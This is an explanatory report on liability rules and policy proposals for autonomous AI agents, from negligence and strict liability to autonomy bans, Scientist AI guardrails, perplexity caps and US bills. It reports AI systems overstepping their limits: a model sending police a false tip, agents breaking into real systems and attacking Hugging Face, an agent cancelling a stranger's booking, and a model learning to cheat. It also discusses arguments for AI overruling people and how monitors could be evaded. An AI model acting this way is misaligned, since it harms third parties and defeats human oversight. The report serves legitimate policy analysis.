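*Negligence* means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The cheesemaker must show that someone owed it a duty of care, breached that duty, and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. If requiring a person to approve new suppliers would cost the bakery €1,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a €30,000 accident from 5% to 1%, the rule would prevent an average of €1,200 of harm a year, so the bakery would be careless not to have it. If the chance fell only from 2% to 0.5%, the benefit would be €450 a year and the bakery could reasonably do without the rule.

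*Agency law* deals with people who act on behalf of others. A business is usually liable for wrongs its employees commit at work, but not for those of an independent contractor. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense, because it is not a legal person. Courts are more likely to treat it as a tool and its acts as those of the business that uses it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Software can also commit a business to a contract. Most American states have a law under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed it.

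*Product liability* makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, often without proof of carelessness. A new EU directive explicitly treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, for injury and for damage to property or data that they do not use solely for work.

| Party | Negligence | Agency law | Product liability |
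|---|---|---|---|
| Storage broker (second firm) | Strong claim if it failed to limit which logins its agent could use | A court may treat the cancellation as the broker's own act | None, unless it built the agent |
| Bakery (deployer) | Possible claim if it was careless to let its agent hire firms unchecked | Probably bound by its contract with the broker, but not usually liable for a contractor's wrongs | None |
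| Purchasing manager (user) | Weak claim, because the instruction was ordinary | Acted for the bakery, which would normally be liable | None |
| Developers of the two agents | Possible claim if they knew that their agents overstepped and gave no warning | Weak claim, because the agents acted for the customers | The EU directive does not cover the cheesemaker's business stock |

The broker is the most promising defendant. The developers' position may have weakened during 2026, because so many public reports of agents misusing logins make it harder to call such behaviour unforeseeable. If the cheesemaker had sold the spoiled cheese and made a customer ill, the customer could have tried a product claim against a developer, but would have had to link the illness to a defect in that developer's agent.

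Finding a defect may be impossible when harm comes from how systems interact. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, gives the example of the 2010 Flash Crash. Automated trading systems reacted to one another and temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value, although no individual system had malfunctioned.

### What happens when no person decided

If a human employee of the broker had used the login, the employee would have committed a wrong and the broker would have to pay, however carefully it had chosen and trained that employee. An AI agent cannot commit a legal wrong, so unless a court treats the agent's act as the broker's own, the cheesemaker must find a person or company that was careless in designing, buying or supervising an agent. If everyone involved took reasonable care, the cheesemaker bears the €30,000 loss.

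The gap is wider where the law requires knowledge or intent, as with fraud and computer misuse, because nobody at the broker knew about the login. Competition law has a related problem because it mainly prohibits agreements between rivals, and pricing agents can keep prices high without an agreement.

The cheesemaker would also struggle to prove a claim, which would require records from the broker, the bakery and two developers. Gardhouse and colleagues use the term "many-hands problem" for cases where several organisations control parts of an agent and none sees the whole risk. The AI Act's six-month rule for logs would not help, because it covers only high-risk systems and neither agent is one. The Act also does not let individuals sue for breaches of it. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

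Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else caused it, so the law doesn't make them automatically liable.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A small case shows how long harm can go unnoticed and how hard it can be to identify the decision that caused it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. The site's records listed the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

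Anthropic told Philadelphia police on 7 October that one of its AI models had sent them a false homicide tip 81 days earlier (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports the police's complaint that nobody had informed them for months. The police had the tip in their records all along but did not know that an AI model had sent it. If the tip had looked more convincing, detectives might have spent that time on a false lead, and the victim's family might have had false hope.

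Anthropic both developed and ran the model, so only one company was involved, but no person had chosen the website, the task or the words. A person who knowingly gives the police false information can face prosecution, but there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it. There would be little harm to compensate in a negligence claim, because nothing came of the tip.

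People had still decided to let a model act on randomly chosen live websites without stopping it from submitting forms, and a court looking for carelessness would probably start with that decision. The police statement also places responsibility on the company by calling on technology companies to take "all appropriate steps necessary" to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

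Responsibility is less clear when two organisations share the work. Some of the break-ins by Claude models happened after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A contract between the two organisations could settle how they split the cost, but a victim would still have to work out which of them had been careless.

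### Strict liability

Under *strict liability*, whoever runs or builds an agent pays for the harm it causes, even if they took every reasonable precaution. Many legal systems already apply this rule to people who keep dangerous wild animals.

The best argument for strict liability is that it makes the business that profits from an agent pay for the harm that remains despite reasonable care. If the bakery's approval rule leaves a 1% yearly chance of a €30,000 accident, the remaining expected harm is €300 a year, which negligence law leaves strangers such as the cheesemaker to bear. Strict liability also gives the business a reason to consider whether to use an agent at all, as well as how carefully to use it.

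The strongest objection is that lawmakers must choose who pays for the harm, and may choose someone who could not have prevented it. A small bakery that uses an agent cannot find flaws in the underlying model, and the developer cannot control every password the bakery gives the agent. Making them jointly liable would help victims, but it could discourage developers from selling to small businesses and small businesses from using harmless agents. Lawmakers could limit joint liability to agents that can do serious damage, such as those that move large sums or control machinery.

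### Compulsory insurance

A right to compensation is worth little if the defendant cannot pay. Suppose a company with €20,000 in assets runs an agent with a 1% yearly chance of causing €1 million of damage. The expected harm is €10,000 a year, but the company can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is €200. It has little reason to buy even a €1,000 safeguard that would halve the risk.

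If the company had to carry full insurance, it would pay a premium of at least €10,000, and the safeguard would save it about €5,000. Insurers could also require safeguards, as they do with fire alarms. The main difficulty is setting the premium, because insurers rely on records of past losses and a new model has none. A flaw in a popular model could also produce thousands of claims at once, more than an insurer could pay. Governments might have to cap claims or cover the largest losses, which would shift part of the risk back to the public.

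### Registration

A public register could link each agent to a responsible company. It would mainly help victims by giving them someone to contact, especially if agents also carried identifiers. With such a system, the Philadelphia police could have learned who sent the tip in July. The AI Act already requires providers to register high-risk systems in an EU database, although some entries, such as those on law enforcement, are not public.

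But a company may start thousands of agents in an hour and end them in the next, so a register of individual agents would always be out of date. Like identifiers, it would do little to help trace agents that have broken out of a test. Registering the companies that run agents would be more practical, though it would not determine who is at fault or provide money for compensation.

### Legal personhood for agents

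In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. A company is already a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts and be sued. An agent with the same status could hold a compensation fund. The cheesemaker could then sue the broker's agent and collect from the fund without first working out which of several companies had been careless.

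The best argument against legal personhood for AI agents is that it could protect the people who created the risk. A company could give its agent a small fund, let it do something dangerous, and leave victims to share whatever the fund held. Lawmakers could require a larger fund, but compulsory insurance achieves the same thing without protecting the company from liability. The threat of a lawsuit also might not make the agent more careful.

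It is also unclear what would count as one legal person when a model can run as many copies. If each OpenAI agent had been a legal person in July 2026, Hugging Face would have had about 700 potential defendants. None would have had money of its own, and most were copies of a model that OpenAI shut down that month.

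## Proposals to limit how much autonomy AI systems are given

Supervision duties and liability rules mostly leave companies free to decide how much autonomy an agent gets. Other proposals would limit what kinds of AI people build, how fast it becomes more capable, or which systems companies may use and release. Several followed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. As of early December, none of the US bills has become law, and the other proposals are either voluntary or not yet implemented.

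### Bans on full autonomy

The most direct proposal is never to build an AI system that acts without any human control. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines full autonomy by how much of a program the model controls.

| Type of system | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
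| Router | Which of several paths to take | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | How to carry out a step, including which tool to use | What the program does |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when and how | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

Mitchell and her three co-authors all worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents would break into 17 months later. They examined 14 values, such as efficiency, privacy and safety. They found that more autonomy can make an agent more helpful but also increases the risks to safety, security and privacy. They found no clear benefit from the last step to full autonomy. As a warning, they cited a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed over 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

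This definition is hard to apply to the agents of 2026. The bakery's purchasing agent would be acceptable if it could only request quotes and place orders. It might not be if it could write and run its own program to compare suppliers, yet coding agents routinely do similar things. Mitchell and colleagues object to code that goes "beyond predefined constraints", so a coding agent in a sandbox may be permitted. In that case, the ban's effectiveness depends on how well the sandbox confines the agent.

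Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, use goals to define full autonomy. At their first level, a system pursues objectives that people set. At the second, it adapts to changes in its environment, and at the third, it develops its own objectives. They call a third-level system fully autonomous if it also lacks responsible human oversight. They want their position to hold indefinitely, because some of their 12 arguments, such as the risk that AI inherits human prejudice, would still apply as the technology improved.

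A rule based on this definition would have missed some of the worst behaviour of 2026. For example, Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders while pursuing an objective its testers had set, so it would count as first or second level. The phrase "develops its own objectives" is also ambiguous, since every useful agent chooses subgoals.

Adewumi and colleagues let developers decide what responsible oversight means in each field. This is understandable, but it leaves out the hardest part, because a supervisor who approves everything would satisfy a rule that only requires someone to be present. Both papers have influenced debate more than law.

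### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed an alternative called "Scientist AI", which would be very capable but have no goals to pursue. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that it would be safe. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing the idea.

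The system's core is a Predictor, a model that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguishes facts from claims. If a mill's website says its flour is the best in the country, the data records only that the mill made this claim. The Predictor must therefore learn to explain why people say and want things, whereas an ordinary language model learns to continue their sentences and may acquire their drives in the process.

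Training also never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone acts on its predictions. A chatbot can learn to flatter people because they reward flattery. Influencing people would not increase the Predictor's reward, so training should give it no incentive to learn how.

A company could use the Predictor as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. Before each important action, the Predictor would estimate the chance of a specified harm if the agent acted and if it did nothing. Suppose the chance is 1% if the agent places a large flour order and 0.1% if it does nothing. The odds of harm are then about ten times higher with the order, a difference of 2.3 in natural log-odds. If the company had set the limit at 1.6, meaning odds about five times higher, the guardrail would block the order.

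Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause a disaster, the Predictor would have to underestimate the harm in many separate answers that fit together. If a disaster took 20 such errors and each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of all 20 would be one in 10²⁰. All 20 would be much more likely if the errors had a common cause, so the argument depends on training not pushing the Predictor towards a coordinated set of errors.

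The proof does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues also have not completed a method for converting the world's text into labelled facts and claims, which may take a huge amount of work. The most serious objection is that anyone could build an agent around the Predictor by adding software that uses its predictions to choose the action that would best achieve a goal, then takes that action. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not rule this out. Companies that want agents would have a commercial reason to do it.

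*AI Safety* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) presents Scientist AI as one layer of protection among several, alongside limits on permissions, independent checks and monitoring that the agent cannot detect. One case in the paper shows where Scientist AI might help. An Australian who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked an OpenClaw agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so it removed the first person on the list. The user immediately told it to reverse this, but it could not. A guardrail that estimated the harm to other customers might have blocked the cancellation, and a booking system that checked who was making the request would have.

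### The case for more autonomy

Human supervision costs money. In the earlier example, it took 25 people to review everything that 50 agents did. If each reviewer costs €40 an hour, review costs €20 for every hour that an agent runs, which could easily be more than the agent itself costs.

Human review also takes time. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. At ten seconds a message, one person would need nearly four working years to read them. In cyber defence, if an attacking agent acts every minute and a defender waits ten minutes for approval of each action, the attacker acts ten times for each action the defender takes.

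These are good reasons not to require human approval for every action, but they only weakly support removing human control altogether. People checked the finished Navier–Stokes proof without reading the messages. A defending agent could be allowed to disconnect a suspicious computer without asking, because people can easily reconnect it, but need approval to delete the computer's files.

A more ambitious argument is that a well-aligned system need not stay under human command. Just as a self-driving car should not let a toddler switch it off, a system with better judgement and good values might be right to overrule people. Adewumi and colleagues discuss Hooker and Kim's version, which is based on Immanuel Kant's view that being autonomous means acting on universal moral principles. On this view, a truly autonomous AI system would have to be ethical.

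Adewumi and colleagues reply that people are autonomous and often behave badly. Hooker and Kim could answer that those people are not acting autonomously in Kant's sense. With that answer, their argument would have little bearing on real machines, because "autonomous" would mean more than acting without approval.

A better argument for keeping AI systems under human command is that nobody can yet reliably tell whether a system is well aligned. Suppose that freeing a system would bring a benefit of 10 if it is aligned and a loss of 1,000 if it is not. Freeing it is then worthwhile only if the chance of misalignment is below about 1%. METR's reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk of catastrophe from its models. If methods for checking alignment improve greatly, the argument for giving AI systems some independence will be stronger. Even then, people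 might prefer to make their own decisions, including some bad ones.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, were among those who signed.

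Developers cannot always tell in advance how capable a new model will be, so a prohibition would need a limit that applies well before superintelligence. The statement does not set one. Senator Bernie Sanders also wants a ban, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026), but in September Congress had no timetable for voting on it.

### Pacing the Frontier

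On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

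Critics accused the signatories of being naive about China and of inviting rules that would favour their own employers, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Some also asked why the companies needed the US government's help to stop work they could stop themselves. One signatory, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, could order such a pause.

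Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) suggests that AI labs deciding whether to slow down face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they both kept it. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.

The two bakeries in the earlier example had the same problem, but they could keep their prices high because each saw the other's price the next morning and could respond. A secret training run may take months to discover. With the bakeries' numbers, an agreement holds only if each side values the next round at least 50% as much as the present one when cheating is noticed after one round, or at least 84% as much when noticing takes four rounds. If the secret run gave the cheater a decisive lead, no later response would matter. A pacing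 agreement therefore needs a quick and reliable way to check what companies are training, which a government could help build.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI proposed a specific measure in November. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one in eight chance has a perplexity of eight. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. In pretraining, companies train a model to predict huge amounts of text. They later use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and follow instructions. Perplexity measures only the results of pretraining.

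Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures even though they would help competitors see where it stood. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and now falls by about 14%.

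On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present such limits as a way to preserve humanity's control over its future. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

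Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He also wrote that people must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", in which AI systems build ever better AI systems by themselves. But he thinks perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it as a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

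Models with similar perplexity can differ in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) finds that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall. A perplexity cap might therefore halve the speed of progress at most, and could do less because companies would put more effort into whatever it didn't cover.

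That would be a particular problem for supervision because it could mean more reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which OpenAI's research model learned to cheat.

The measure can also be manipulated. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on text containing that letter because it would give such text zero probability. If a model instead gave one word in a hundred a probability a million times too low, its loss would rise by about 0.14, enough to hide almost a year of progress at OpenAI's recent pace. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors would probably notice crude tricks like these, but think subtler ones could be hard to distinguish from legitimate changes in training.

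One concern about a cap is that it could create an "overhang" of progress that companies have made but not used. Suppose a cap lasts a year while researchers keep finding better training methods. When the cap ends, a company could apply all of those methods at once and make most of the year's missed progress in a few months. Someone could also steal the methods before the cap ends.

Larsen and colleagues still support a cap on perplexity if a reasonable third party enforces it, because even a temporary delay would provide more time and companies could add other limits later. They would also prefer to restrict research on better pretraining methods. Their position seems sensible because, although a cap would be inadequate on its own, it is one of the few proposals with a number that outsiders could check.

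### Bills before the US Congress

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven cleared committee during the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The AI Kill Switch Act, from July, would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce a kill switch bill in September. Such a duty is easy to justify, but it would help only after someone notices a problem, and only with copies the developer still controls.

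*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
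| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Government staff inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |

The FRONTIER Act began with support from both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, announced it on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, that version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for the most advanced models. The revised version would not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

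The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with autonomy. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, to limit how fast companies make their models more capable and to require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That liability could have given the cheesemaker in the earlier example of the spoiled cheese a much better claim against the developers.

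Hashim and colleagues' main objection is that most of the draft's measures would begin only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. By comparison, OpenAI's agents took seven months in 2026 to double the estimated share of two- to four-hour research tasks they completed without human help. The draft has one Republican sponsor, Maloy, so its chances of becoming law are uncertain. Meanwhile, a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

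### The Paris Call and the United Nations

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

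Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Altman had already urged the UN Security Council in September to adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI. An international agreement could cover countries beyond the reach of US law, but governments would have to agree on what to limit and let someone verify compliance.

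### Groups of agents

Most of these proposals would limit individual models or agents, but the attack on Hugging Face depended partly on agents working together. A perplexity cap would not have restricted how many copies OpenAI ran, how long it ran them or what they could send one another. A rule against agents that develop their own objectives also would not clearly apply to an agent that accepts an assignment from another agent.

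Lu and Bengio list uncontrolled coordination as a separate kind of failure, which calls for controls on the surrounding system as well as on the model. A guardrail that checks each action separately could still miss a plan made up of harmless-looking steps by different agents, so it would need to monitor the whole group's actions together.

Liability under the SAFE AI Act might work better for groups whose agents all come from one developer, because that developer would be responsible for all of them. When agents from several developers act together, a court would have to divide liability among the developers.

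### Internal use before release

The MONITOR Act's main requirement applies when a company releases a model. It might not have affected the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release that model. The SAFE AI Act would be a major improvement because it would require tests before a company uses a model internally. But a rule that starts after testing would still come too late, since the attack happened during a test and the agents had begun leaving one another messages during training. CAISI would need to use its power over human oversight to set rules for training and testing too, such as requiring isolation, monitoring and a pause after serious alerts.

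A perplexity limit would apply earlier, since a company can measure a model's loss during training. It would catch a model that was too capable under the agreed measure, but not a less capable one that had learned to behave badly.

### Developers who do not sign

Voluntary limits may give an advantage to whoever ignores them. Suppose the nearest developer outside an agreement is eight months behind the leaders. If the leaders pause for a year and the outsider keeps up its pace, it will end up four months ahead. It might progress more slowly if it depends on copying the leaders, or faster if it steals the methods they are holding back.

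A US law would bind American companies whether or not they agreed to it, which is its main advantage over the Paris Call or a pact among companies. It would have less effect on developers abroad. Governments could restrict those developers' supply of advanced chips, which only a few companies make, but that would not stop people from running powerful models they had already downloaded.
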